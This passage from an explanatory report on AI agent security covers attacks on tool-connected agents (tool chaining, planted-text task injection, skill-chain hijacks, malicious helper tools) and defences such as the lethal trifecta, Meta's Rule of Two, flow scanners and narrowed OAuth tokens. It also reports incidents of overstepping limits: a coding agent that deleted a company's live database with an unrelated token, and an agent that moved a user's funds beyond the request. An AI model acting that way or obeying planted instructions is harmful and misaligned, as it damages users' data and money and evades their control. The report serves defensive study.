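In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues used two live MCP servers, one for files and one for controlling a web browser. The attacker saw only the tool descriptions and had to discover everything else through the agent. On 32 tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the attacker succeeded 35.5% of the time when it had already prepared a chain and tested it on the live servers, and 12.5% of the time when it improvised. These rates correspond to roughly 11 and four tasks, so the test is too small to give a precise rate. The attacker could also talk to the agent directly and test chains on the servers, which the sender of an invoice usually can't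 do.

The study also tested an instruction telling the agent to weigh the possible harms and benefits before each call, taking earlier requests into account. On GPT-4.1, this cut the success rate of the attacker's first message from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third message, the success rate was back up to 86.7% because the attacker had rephrased its request after each refusal. A list of safety rules drawn from earlier attacks remained more effective, but the final success rate was still 78.1%.

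Li and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the exact wording of the defence did 7 to 10 percentage points worse than one who didn't. That attacker began trying to argue around the defence, for example by presenting the request as hypothetical, which gave the agent more reason to refuse. Plain requests worked better because they followed naturally from the conversation.

### AgentLAB's results by model

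*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) tested newer models on 644 harmful tasks using five types of drawn-out attack. In one type, tool chaining, the user is again the attacker. It follows the STAC method, but the attacker can send up to 20 messages and rewrites those that fail.

In task injection, the attacker plants text that adds steps connecting the user's task to the attacker's. For example, when a user asks the agent to add a calendar event, the planted text might lead it to search the user's email first, and the search then seems to justify sending a message.

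| Model | Tool chaining (attacker is the user) | Task injection (attacker plants text) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 0.0% |

Tool chaining worked on every model, while the success of task injection varied sharply between models. One likely reason is that training a model to discount text from tools doesn't help when the attacker is the user. A model's resistance to planted text is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave if someone takes over an employee's account.

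Spreading the planted text over several steps also made a difference. A single planted message succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 2.1% of cases, about a tenth of the rate for task injection. But the task injection attacker could see the agent's tool calls and reasoning and adjust the text in response. An attacker who can only send an email and wait would probably succeed less often than the table shows.

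The fake invoice matches neither column exactly, because it comes from outside, as in task injection, but asks for something that fits the manager's request. A model that ignores an unexpected order to email a stranger might still update a supplier's bank details while entering invoices.

Some of AgentLAB's chains contain a call whose input is plainly harmful on its own. In one, the user asks the agent to save a holiday itinerary, add an appendix and email it to a friend. The user describes the appendix as instructions for building a barbecue, but its text explains how to make a bomb.

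This may help explain why checking individual messages had some effect. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, reduced the success rate of tool chaining to between 46.7% and 66.5%, depending on the agent. Such a filter can catch bomb instructions, but it has much less to detect in the patent example or the fake invoice, where the text of every request looks ordinary.

### Results on newer models

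Two studies of skill chains tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in STAC or AgentLAB, and reached different results. One skill can influence the next through what it leaves behind, such as a file or a note in the context.

*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was much more vulnerable when an attack was split across several skills than when it was contained in one. The full chain succeeded in 84.3% of attempts, compared with 17.4% when one skill held all the instructions for the task and the attack, and 3.5% when one skill stated the unwanted aim openly.

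The chain included a record of whether the action was authorised. When the researchers changed that record to "unauthorised", the attack on GPT-5.4 worked in only 27.0% of attempts, down from 84.3%. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a similar drop, to 20.0% from 75.7%. Much of the attack's strength evidently came from the agent accepting a false record, as the furniture company's assistant does with the altered supplier record on Friday. Even when the record said "unauthorised", GPT-5.4 still did what the attacker wanted in 38.7% of attempts that tampered with the agent's output.

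Another attack in the study, Work Loop, made GPT-5.4 use 15 times as many tokens for the task, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 times in the control runs. Providers usually bill by the token, a unit of text, so the owner of the API key would pay for the difference, though every request to the provider would be valid.

*CompoSkill* (2026) found GPT-5.4 more cautious. The paper's attacks used three skills that passed a security scanner individually. The first exposed something sensitive, the second passed it along, and the third could send data out or run a dangerous command. The agent had to find and combine the skills itself while doing what looked like ordinary office work.

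GPT-5.4 assembled these chains of permitted calls less often than DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4, run in an agent program called Nanobot, assembled the chain in 64.1% of runs and completed the harmful step in 45.6%. Other models also often stopped before the end of the chain.

The two studies used different skills and tasks, so neither gives a general failure rate for GPT-5.4. Perhaps the model tends not to combine skills on its own initiative but readily follows a chain once a record marks the action as authorised. That would fit both results, but neither study tested it directly.

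### Damage without an attacker

An agent can also chain calls into a harmful sequence when nobody is trying to trick it. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups on 24 April 2026.

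*Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, by Raj, quotes the fullest account, a post on X by the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task when a credential did not match. To fix the problem, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting the volume. The call took nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

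Each step was possible because the agent could read the file and the token was valid and covered deletion. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and whoever made the token had meant it for domains. If the token had worked only for domains, the last call would have failed.

When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. This is plausible, but the public account comes mainly from Crane. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports that others thought user error could not be ruled out.

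Reports also differ on what the company lost for good. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says PocketOS recovered its data two days later. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) says recovery took more than two days, relied partly on a three-month-old backup and left some recent data permanently missing. Meanwhile, some rental companies could not find the bookings of customers who had arrived to collect their cars.

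Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, also describe a case in which a user asked Claude Code to close one position on the cryptocurrency exchange Bitget. The user reported that it wrote and ran code that also transferred about 1,446 USDT (a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar), nearly the whole balance, from one of the user's wallets to the one for futures, which are bets on later prices. The money stayed in the user's own accounts but may have been at greater risk in the futures wallet.

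To find out how common such cases are, Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They sorted the reports with the help of a language model, and researchers reviewed the results. They identified 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. The largest group of damaging cases was 65 in which databases, files or code were deleted, mostly by coding agents.

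These counts depend on who chooses to publish. Deletions are probably overrepresented, because a company can quietly correct a wrong record but can't easily hide a deleted database from customers. The collection also includes incidents outside connected services, such as driverless taxis that stopped in traffic. Reports rose sharply from December 2025, but more companies were using coding agents by then, and the study does not show whether each agent had become more likely to cause damage.

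In 23 cases, the harm was not visible at first. For example, some agents invented records, and others undid people's work without telling them. Such errors can spread like the false bank details, because later calls rely on the altered data.

AgentCanary has 55 tasks in which an agent can cause harm with no attacker involved. The user's request is innocent but vague or urgent, and a careless shortcut would cause damage that may be irreversible. The safe response is to look before changing anything, limit the action to what the user clearly meant, and ask the user if their intent is still unclear.

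At the furniture company, the manager might ask the assistant to remove duplicate suppliers. The database has two entries for Calder Joinery, one with its current bank account and one with an account it closed last year. The entry with the closed account is older and has more order history, so the assistant keeps it and deletes the other. The database accepts the deletion because the token permits it, and the manager did ask for a duplicate to be deleted. On Friday the assistant sends the payment to the closed account.

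## Finding dangerous combinations of connected tools

SalesBleed relied on a combination of abilities in one agent. A company can search for such combinations before an attack, because they depend on which tools the agent has, not on the wording of any planted text.

### Labelling each tool

The reviewer lists every tool the agent can use and checks whether each one reads content that outsiders can write, whether it reads private data, and whether it sends data out or changes something. A tool may do several of these things or none. The agent is exposed if its tools together do all three, even if no single tool does.

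Suppose a salesperson at the furniture company has a separate assistant with three connectors. One fetches new posts from a trade forum, one reads the customer database but cannot edit it, and one posts messages in a chat channel that the company shares with its suppliers. The table compares these connectors with the email connector on the manager's assistant.

| Connector | Reads what outsiders write | Reads private data | Sends data out or changes something |
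|---|---|---|---|
| Trade forum (salesperson) | Yes | No | No |
| Customer database, read-only (salesperson) | No | Yes | No |
| Supplier chat, posting only (salesperson) | No | No | Yes |
| Email (manager) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A dishonest supplier could plant instructions in a forum post, and the assistant might copy customer records into the shared channel, where the supplier could read them. A reviewer who approved the three connectors one at a time would have found only one label on each. The manager's assistant is exposed through its email connector alone.

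The labels depend on how the company has set up each connector. The customer database has a "no" in the first column only if staff enter every record. If the website's contact form also creates records, strangers can write to the database. The reviewer also has to count abilities that come with the host, such as displaying images, because an image address can be used to send data out. A tool that fetches any web page needs two labels because it reads text by strangers and the address it requests can contain private data.

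### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

The best-known version of this check is in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The three capabilities are access to the user's private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. Untrusted content is any text or image an attacker controls that could reach the model. If an agent combines all three, Willison warns, an attacker "can easily trick it into accessing your private data" and sending it on.

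Willison points out that a single connector can have all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file. It could then publish the code in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant that can read invoices and edit suppliers' bank details but cannot send anything out does not meet Willison's definition. A fraudster could still use it to redirect a payment.

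Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not work autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

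Meta's example is an email assistant that summarises new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies. The developer can make it safer by removing any one property, but each choice has a drawback. If it processed messages only from trusted senders, the furniture company's assistant would ignore new customers, and a fraudster using a supplier's stolen mailbox would still get through. Without access to sensitive data, the assistant could not search the inbox. The developer could also restrict sending to trusted recipients or require a person to check each draft. Either option keeps most of the assistant's functions, but the second depends on someone reading the drafts carefully.

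An agent may also switch from one permitted pair of capabilities to another. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any instructions it picked up on the web could not then make it send the data out.

Starting a new session is less reliable if the old one saved something. In the invoice fraud, the session that paid the supplier on Friday read only the company's own database, so it appeared to have just two of the properties, but the false account number in that database had come from outside.

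Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and a user may approve a warning without reading it.

### How exposure grows with the number of connectors

A simple formula shows why adding connectors matters. Suppose each connector has a probability p of having a given property. The probability that it lacks the property is 1 − p, and the probability that all n connectors lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one therefore has it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the three properties are independent of one another, the probability that the connectors cover all of them is:

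(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)³

With an illustrative value of p = 0.3, this gives about 3% for one connector, 58% for five and 92% for ten. The percentage rises quickly at first because different connectors can supply different properties, then levels off because most sets already cover all three.

The formula assumes that people choose connectors at random, but they choose them to do a job. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects a data warehouse, email, customer support and two systems for tracking work. The job needs connectors that bring in outside requests, provide internal data and let the agent respond, so a set like this may cover all three properties with fewer connectors than the formula predicts. However, an analyst who connects ten read-only sources of internal data may never have an exposed agent.

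The properties within a connector are also correlated. Most email connectors that read messages can send them too, while a weather forecast connector may have little access to anything private. The three properties have different probabilities.

Even a correct value would measure exposure, not the chance of an attack. An attacker still has to put text where the agent will read it, the model has to follow it, and the calls have to go through without a user stopping them. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the same exposed chain usually leaked data with some models and never leaked it with two others.

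### A census of MCP tools

Zhao and colleagues took a census of 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers and labelled those that could carry out any of the three stages of their attack: fetching text from outside, reading private data, and sending or publishing text externally. They did not look for tools that only change something, so a tool that deletes records or pays a supplier could go unlabelled.

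A language model read the descriptions and accepted inputs of all of a server's tools together and proposed labels for each tool. Three reviewers checked the labels, settling disagreements by majority vote, and identified 5,666 potentially risky tools. The researchers then asked Cursor to run each of these tools and checked whether it did what its description claimed, using fake private data and marked text where they could. They confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2% of all servers).

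| Confirmed ability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 370 |

Some tools and servers appear in more than one row. Nineteen tools had more than one ability, and two had all three. Two servers also covered all three. The published breakdown accounts for only 368 of the 370 servers. Some of the risky servers were popular, with 82 having at least 100 stars (similar to bookmarks) on GitHub.

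Many of the 4,604 tools that failed the second stage may still be usable in an attack. About 30% of the servers needed tokens that the researchers could not easily get, for example because the service required a credit card or a company login. Others needed complicated setup or did not run reliably.

The email results suggest that the census substantially undercounted servers that fetch outside text. It included 54 servers for communication and email but counted only three as fetching outside text, even though strangers can write to any inbox. Some of the 54 may only send notifications. The census probably undercounted tools that can send data out too. It counted only six as both fetching outside text and sending data out, while Willison would count any tool that can request a web address the agent chooses as a way to send data out.

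The test could also make a tool look easier to misuse than it is. Each request told Cursor which tool to run, so a confirmed result showed that the tool worked but did not show that planted text could make an agent choose it. The researchers' separate test of complete chains is better evidence that planted text can do this.

### Pynt's figure of 92%

The most widely repeated figure on combined connectors comes from Pynt, which sells API security testing. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* examined 281 popular set-ups from public documentation and well-known open-source frameworks. It labelled connectors by whether they processed input from an untrusted source and whether they exposed a sensitive capability, such as running code or calling a powerful API.

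Pynt (2025) reported that 72% of the connectors it studied exposed a sensitive capability, 13% accepted untrusted input, and 9% did both, which it called high risk. Pynt's *State of MCP Security* estimates the risk from combining connectors at 36% for two, 52% for three and 92% for ten. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an outside summary, adds an estimate of about 71% for five and notes that Yosef did not disclose how he calculated Pynt's estimates.

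The table compares them with the formula. The third column uses the census's share of servers for each property. The last column uses Pynt's own figures of 72% and 13%, assumes independence, and covers two properties instead of three.

| Connectors | Formula, p = 0.3 | Formula, census shares | Pynt's estimate | Independence, Pynt's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.5% | 36% | 22% |
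| 3 | 28% | 1.5% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 58% | 5% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 23% | 92% | 75% |

The figure 92% appears in two columns by coincidence. The illustrative formula requires three properties and uses an invented value of p, while Pynt's estimate requires two properties.

Pynt's risk figures for combined connectors are higher than its rates for single connectors would produce if the connectors were chosen at random. A high-risk pair must contain at least one connector that accepts untrusted input. If 13% of connectors do, at most 26% of random pairs can contain one, but Pynt's figure for high-risk pairs is 36%. For three connectors, the limit is 39% and Pynt's figure is 52%. Pynt may have looked at combinations that people actually use, which could mix web readers and code tools more often than chance would, but this can't be confirmed without knowing its method.

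VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* describes the estimate for ten connectors as a 92% probability of exploitation. Pynt used similar wording, but its labels identify set-ups in which an attack is possible, without accounting for the chance that someone will try one or that the model will follow the attacker's instructions. Pynt did show that some set-ups were exploitable in practice. In one, a crafted email received through an agent's email connector led the agent to run code with another connector without asking the user.

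### When the attacker supplies a tool

In the attacks described so far, the connectors were not malicious and the attacker only planted text. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui et al., 2025) studies what happens when one of the tools is malicious. A tool normally can't read another tool's results directly, but it can request them from the model.

The malicious tool is disguised as a helper for a popular one. In one of the study's examples, the agent uses a flight-search tool, and the malicious tool supposedly checks that the user has entered the right location. It requests the user's current address for this check. The request seems relevant, so the model supplies the address if it is in the context, and the tool can send it to its operator. A malicious tool can also alter data that passes through it, for example by raising a share price before the agent reports it.

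The researchers built a program called Chord to test tools from public collections for LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. Chord uses a language model to write a malicious helper for each target tool. It then gives an agent five tasks that need the target and records whether the agent also calls the helper before or after the target. If so, Chord tests whether the helper can collect the target's data or corrupt its inputs or results.

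Of 66 tools, 50 (reported as 75%) failed the first test because the agent called the malicious helper at least once in five tries. The helper could collect data connected with 48 of the tools and corrupt the work of 45. The researchers checked each result by hand and found no false alarms.

The weakness behind the 75% figure, or 50 tools, is in how a model chooses tools from their descriptions rather than in programming errors, so the developer of a flight-search tool can't repair it. The attacker also has to persuade someone to install the helper. The tests used GPT-4o by default, which is an older model, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers found that models with stronger reasoning were usually more susceptible, because they identified how the helper and the target fitted together.

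The researchers also selected the 66 tools from 281 they had collected, leaving out those that required a paid account or a complicated set-up.

Because of this attack, a reviewer should label a tool from an unknown developer as both a way for data to leave and a source of outside content, unless they trust its operator. This applies even to a location checker, which seems to have none of the three properties, because the operator can receive whatever the agent gives the tool and choose what the tool returns.

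### Automated flow analysis and false alarms

Checking combinations by hand is impractical because the census's confirmed tools could form about 38 million sets with one tool for each stage. With labelling, a program examines each tool only once and then combines the labels of the tools a user has installed.

Invariant Labs (2025), by then part of the security company Snyk, introduced a scanner that finds these combinations using what it calls toxic flow analysis. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way of sending that data out. None of the actions has to be malicious on its own.

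The current version, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, finds the settings of hosts such as Claude Code and Cursor on the user's computer and examines the connectors they list. In a sample result, it warns of a possible data leak and a possible destructive action. By default, the scanner names only the top three tools that could take part in a flow, so a user who removes those three may leave the flow open through a fourth. The user can ask the scanner to list all of them.

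Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) calls the technique "emerging" and places it in the consultancy's "Assess" category, for ideas worth exploring. A warning may be wrong because a tool does less than its description suggests, or because the company has restricted it in a way the scanner can't see, such as letting a chat tool post only in one internal channel. Other warnings will be correct but of little help. For example, any assistant that can read and answer email should trigger one, but its owner already knows it can do both.

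Analysing a connector's code avoids relying on its description. Taint analysis follows data from an untrusted source through a program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command. *Agent Audit* (2026) points out that general analysers such as Semgrep and CodeQL do not treat the model's output as an untrusted source. They can therefore miss a connector that passes this output straight into a command.

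Some newer analysers follow this kind of data. The one in *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) tracks it both from the model's request into the connector and from outside content back to the model. It found 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers among 15,452 repositories, a far smaller share than the 27.2% in the census. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the code analysis looked for unsafe handling of data, while the census also counted tools that worked as intended, such as one that reads a file on request.

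False alarms are common in this work too. *ToFu* (2026) compared several automated testers for MCP servers. One of them, VIPER-MCP, uses taint analysis to find suspicious code and then has an agent try to exploit it. The analysis flagged 48 servers, and the agent confirmed flaws in 11. The other 37 may include both false alarms and real flaws the agent failed to trigger. In ToolFuzz's own evaluation, 46% of that tester's warnings about tools returning incorrect results were wrong.

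Running an attack, as Chord does, gives firmer results, but only for tools that the tester can set up. A scanner that reads descriptions can cover nearly everything a user has installed, but it produces more doubtful warnings. Its results go out of date when the user adds a connector or a server changes a tool's description, so the host needs to repeat the scan then or apply the labels while the agent runs.

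## Limiting what a token allows

A scanner may flag that the furniture company's assistant reads strangers' email and can also make payments. The manager needs both connectors for help with invoices, but she can give the assistant more limited credentials. OAuth and its later extensions provide several ways to limit them, and each stops a different attack.

### Narrow scopes

An assistant that only answers questions about suppliers can work with a read-only scope. Planted text could still make it look up records, but the database would refuse any call that changed a bank account number, whether or not the model noticed that something was wrong.

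Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), when a host first contacts a remote server without a token, the server should refuse and list the scopes that the request needs, and the host should ask the user for only those. If the server sends no list, the host asks for every scope in the server's published description. That description should contain the minimum for basic use, but a developer who lists every scope will give every user's assistant a broad token.

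A token can also gain scopes over time. If the assistant tries an action its token doesn't cover, the server rejects the request and names the missing scope. The host should request a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one, so the assistant can continue its other work. An assistant that needed to edit one record on Tuesday may therefore still be able to edit records on Friday. Planted text might prompt a call that needs a wider scope. The user would see a genuine consent screen in the middle of her task, and might approve it without asking why it had appeared.

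Each service decides which scopes exist, and many offer only broad ones. PocketOS lost its database because a token made for managing web domains also permitted deleting storage. *AI Agents and the OAuth Trust Problem at Scale* (2026), by the cloud security company Netskope, contrasts an agent that can open every code repository and edit the user's calendar with one limited to a single repository. Netskope adds that the November 2025 revision of MCP left developers to decide the permissions for each tool. A connector could therefore use the same broad token for a tool that reads invoices and one that pays them.

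An API key may have no scopes. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, found that 51% of agentic chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Discussing this finding in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), the company's head blames convenience and says the business users who set up these chatbots often understand passwords and keys but not OAuth.

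### Short lifetimes

If someone finds the assistant's credential in a log three months after a script printed it, an API key would probably still work, but an access token that lasted an hour would have expired.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens. For programs that can't keep a secret, such as desktop applications, it also requires providers to replace the refresh token at each use. If a thief copies a refresh token, the thief and the application will eventually both present the same one, and the provider can detect the theft.

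Many services have much looser defaults. According to Netskope, credentials on the major business platforms last until someone revokes them, and any time limits often depend on inactivity. An assistant that checks the inbox every night would never reach such a limit. Netskope also estimates that a company with 1,000 employees could have 50,000 live tokens, but this assumes five agents per employee and ten connections per agent.

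A token with a fixed expiry date can also long outlast the work it was issued for. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, imagines an agent with a 90-day token. The agent finishes its task on day 10, the employee leaves the company on day 30, and on day 45 the agent reads customer data with the still-valid token. Kolhe, who works on agent products at Okta, argues that the token should end with the task. Similarly, Token Security found that 65.4% of the chatbots it studied had never been used, yet their credentials still worked.

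A short token lifetime does little against a fast thief. The Klue thieves made their burst of requests well within the life of a one-hour token. Netskope's suggested lifetime of 60 seconds would leave them less time, but the assistant would then need a longer-lived credential to obtain each new token, and a thief could steal that. Expiry also doesn't stop attacks that use planted text, because the assistant's software gets a fresh token whenever it needs one.

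### Tokens for one service only

Suppose one authorization server, the program that issues tokens, serves two of the furniture company's MCP servers, one for staff chat and one for the customer database. A thief finds a chat token in a log and sends it to the database server. That server checks the signature, issuer and expiry time, which are all valid. If it checks nothing else, the thief can read customer records with a token meant for chat. Archestra's *Audience-bound tokens, in one example* describes this attack and attributes it to a missing check.

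RFC 8707, an extension to OAuth, lets the host name the server it wants to use when it asks for a token. The authorization server writes that name into the token as its audience, so the database server can reject a token issued for the chat server. Someone who steals that token can still use it to read the chat.

MCP hosts must name the server in every token request, and MCP servers must check that each token is meant for them. But the authorization server has to support the extension for naming servers, because it writes the audience (the server the token is meant for) into the token. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software to developers, describes the requirements for hosts and MCP servers as "still widely omitted", although the requirement for hosts dates from June 2025.

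### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

A connector can undo this protection by forwarding the token it receives. For example, when a host sends a token to a remote connector that then has to call the customer database, the developer can save work by having the connector send the same token on. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) calls it token passthrough when a connector forwards a token to the service behind it without checking that the token was intended for the connector.

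Passthrough works only if the connector or the database ignores the token's audience, or if the token names both. In each case, someone who steals the token in one place can use it in the other. The MCP guidance also warns that services may rely on a token's audience to limit the number of requests, check their contents or monitor traffic. If the connector forwards the assistant's token, the database may treat the connector's requests as the assistant's own and apply the wrong limits.

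MCP therefore requires a connector to get a separate token for each service it calls.

Some connectors have broken this rule by default. Nextcloud MCP server's *ADR-005*, a design record, describes a connector to Nextcloud, which companies use to store and share files. The connector could exchange the agent's token for a new one, but this option was off by default, so it passed the original token on to Nextcloud. The record proposes removing passthrough altogether.

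### Tokens tied to their holder

RFC 9449, usually known as DPoP, replaces a bearer token with one tied to the software that requested it. The connector creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, and the authorization server links the public one to the token. With each request, the connector signs a short statement of the time, request type and destination address with the private key. The service checks the signature against the public key, and a thief who copies the token from a log can't produce a valid signature.

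This would help less in a break-in like the one at Drift, because an attacker inside the company's cloud account may find the private key next to the tokens. If hardware holds the key and signs requests without releasing it, the attacker can't copy it but can still get requests signed while they control the software.

Holder binding does not stop an agent from misusing its token. The connector signs a request in the same way whether planted text prompted it or the manager wanted it. The signed statement also leaves out the request body, where a payment's recipient and amount would normally be.

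Both the connector and the service have to support DPoP. The July 2026 revision of MCP addresses token theft by requiring secure storage and recommending short token lifetimes, but it does not require tokens to be bound to their holders.

### Exchanging a user's token for a narrower one

A connector that isn't allowed to forward the manager's token can exchange it for a new one under RFC 8693. The connector sends her token to an authorization server and asks for one that, for example, works only at the customer database and permits only reading. If it also sends a token that identifies the assistant, the new token can name the manager as the user and the assistant as the party acting for her.

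The database can record both the employee's name and the agent's. Netskope compares a log entry that records only that an application accessed GitHub with one that records the agent, the employee, the file and the time. At the furniture company, the more detailed log would distinguish the manager's own edits from the assistant's, but it would not show whose words had prompted the assistant.

Exchanging a token under RFC 8693 does not guarantee that the new token allows less than the old one. The authorization server decides what to issue, and it may return a token that names only the user, so the service can't tell that an agent was involved. If one agent passes a task to another, the token can list the whole chain, but the service must base its access decision only on the user and the latest agent.

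The authorization server also has to trust the token it receives. This is simple when one company runs everything, but the furniture company's assistant and database come from different companies.

### How the MCP rules changed in 2025 and 2026

The June 2025 revision separated the jobs of issuing and checking tokens, which a single program could previously do. According to Auth0, which sells login software, the revision formally defined the MCP server's role as checking tokens. An authorization server, which may be a separate service, issues them. Descope, another login company, notes that hosts previously fell back on standard addresses when they didn't know where to send a user to sign in. Since June 2025, MCP servers have had to publish the name of the authorization server they use.

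The current revision, released on 28 July 2026, addresses mix-up attacks, which can arise when one host connects to many servers. In these attacks, a hostile authorization server tricks the host into sending it a sign-in code that an honest one issued. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the host to check the issuer's name, if the response contains one, before using the code. Authorization servers should include the name but don't yet have to, so a host may have nothing to check. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a future version will require hosts to reject responses without a name.

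Hosts must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate and never present them to a different one. The revision discourages letting any application register itself automatically with an authorization server. Instead, an application publishes a description of itself at a web address, where the authorization server reads it. This alone does not stop one program on a user's computer from impersonating another, so the rules recommend an extra warning in such cases.

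Authorization is still optional in MCP, and these rules cover only connectors that communicate over the web. The furniture company's payment connector runs locally, so the 2025 and 2026 changes do not affect it.

### The invoice assistant before and after narrowing

Suppose the payment service supports every control described so far, and the company replaces its API key with a token. The scopes in this example are invented, and few services include an amount limit in a scope.

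| | API key | Narrowed token | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Pay anyone any amount, refund customers | Pay suppliers in the database, up to £5,000 each | Planted text that asks for a refund to a stranger |
| Lifetime | Until someone revokes it | Ten minutes | Use of a copy from an old log |
| Who can use it | Anyone with a copy | The connector with the private key | Use of a copied token on another computer |
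| Name in the log | The company | The manager, with the assistant acting for her | None, but an investigator can identify the assistant |

On Friday the assistant still sends £4,200 to the fraudster. Calder Joinery is a supplier in the database, the amount is under the limit, and the token is a few minutes old. The right connector signs the request, and the log correctly records the manager and the assistant. None of these checks covers the account number, which the assistant changed on Tuesday.

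Narrowing the database token would have been more useful. To enter an invoice, the assistant has to read the supplier's record and add an entry, but not change bank details. If the database had a separate scope for bank details, it could have refused Tuesday's edit. If the only scopes are "read records" and "edit records", the manager has to choose between an assistant that can't enter invoices and one that can change account numbers.

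RFC 9396 (Rich Authorization Requests) allows much more precise permissions. Instead of a general scope for payments, the assistant could ask for permission to pay £4,200 to one account. But on Friday it would copy the account number from the altered record, so the permission would name the fraudster's account. The manager could still catch the fraud if the approval screen showed the account number and she compared it with an old invoice.

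People can also bypass a limit that gets in the way of their work. In another of the NordLayer cases that Udinmwen reports, a user found the official connection too limited and created a second token. At the furniture company, a salesperson could do the same by creating a personal access token in the database's settings and pasting it into an assistant. The narrow scopes of the approved connection would not apply to the new token, and revoking that connection would not disable it. The NordLayer case does not show how common such workarounds are, but a company can make them less tempting by responding quickly to requests for wider scopes.

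### Central control of agent connections

When employees connect services to an assistant themselves, the company's identity provider, which they use to sign in to work applications, has no record of the connections. Cross App Access gives the identity provider a role in approving them. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies how it works.

When the manager signs in to the assistant, the identity provider gives the assistant's software a signed statement of who she is. The software sends this statement back and asks for access to the customer database. If company policy allows it, the identity provider issues a grant, a signed message addressed to the database's authorization server that names the manager and the assistant. The software exchanges the grant with that server for an access token. The server already trusts the identity provider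 for sign-in, but it still decides whether to accept the grant and which scopes to allow.

The company can therefore block an agent it has not approved, and an employee can't connect a personal account by mistake. When someone leaves, the identity provider can refuse new grants, but an access token the database has already issued may work until it expires. This control doesn't cover services that accept fixed keys, and it wouldn't cover the salesperson's second token.

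Central control can also give an assistant more connections than its user would have chosen. In the Model Context Protocol's version, an administrator enables a server once, and the host connects to it without a consent screen when a permitted user signs in. An administrator who enables ten servers for a department gives everyone in it the same tools, including any dangerous combination of them.

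The specification is still a draft, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the publisher of the OAuth standards, is developing. Drafts last at most six months, so the version dated 21 May 2026 was due to expire on 22 November unless the group replaced it. MCP nevertheless adopted the method as an optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Carleton (2026) declared it stable on 18 June 2026 in a publication of the same name.

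Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Claude and VS Code were among the first hosts. WorkOS lists ten services whose connectors worked with the extension in Claude, including Slack, Notion and Atlassian. None of the ten is a payment service. Okta (2026) counted more than 25 early adopters in June. These are companies that make hosts, connectors and login software, so the count does not show how many businesses use the extension to control their agents.

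### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the broader question of how a company should identify its agents and decide what they may do. On 5 February 2026, NIST (2026) published a concept paper and invited comments until 2 April. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST received more than 600 responses.

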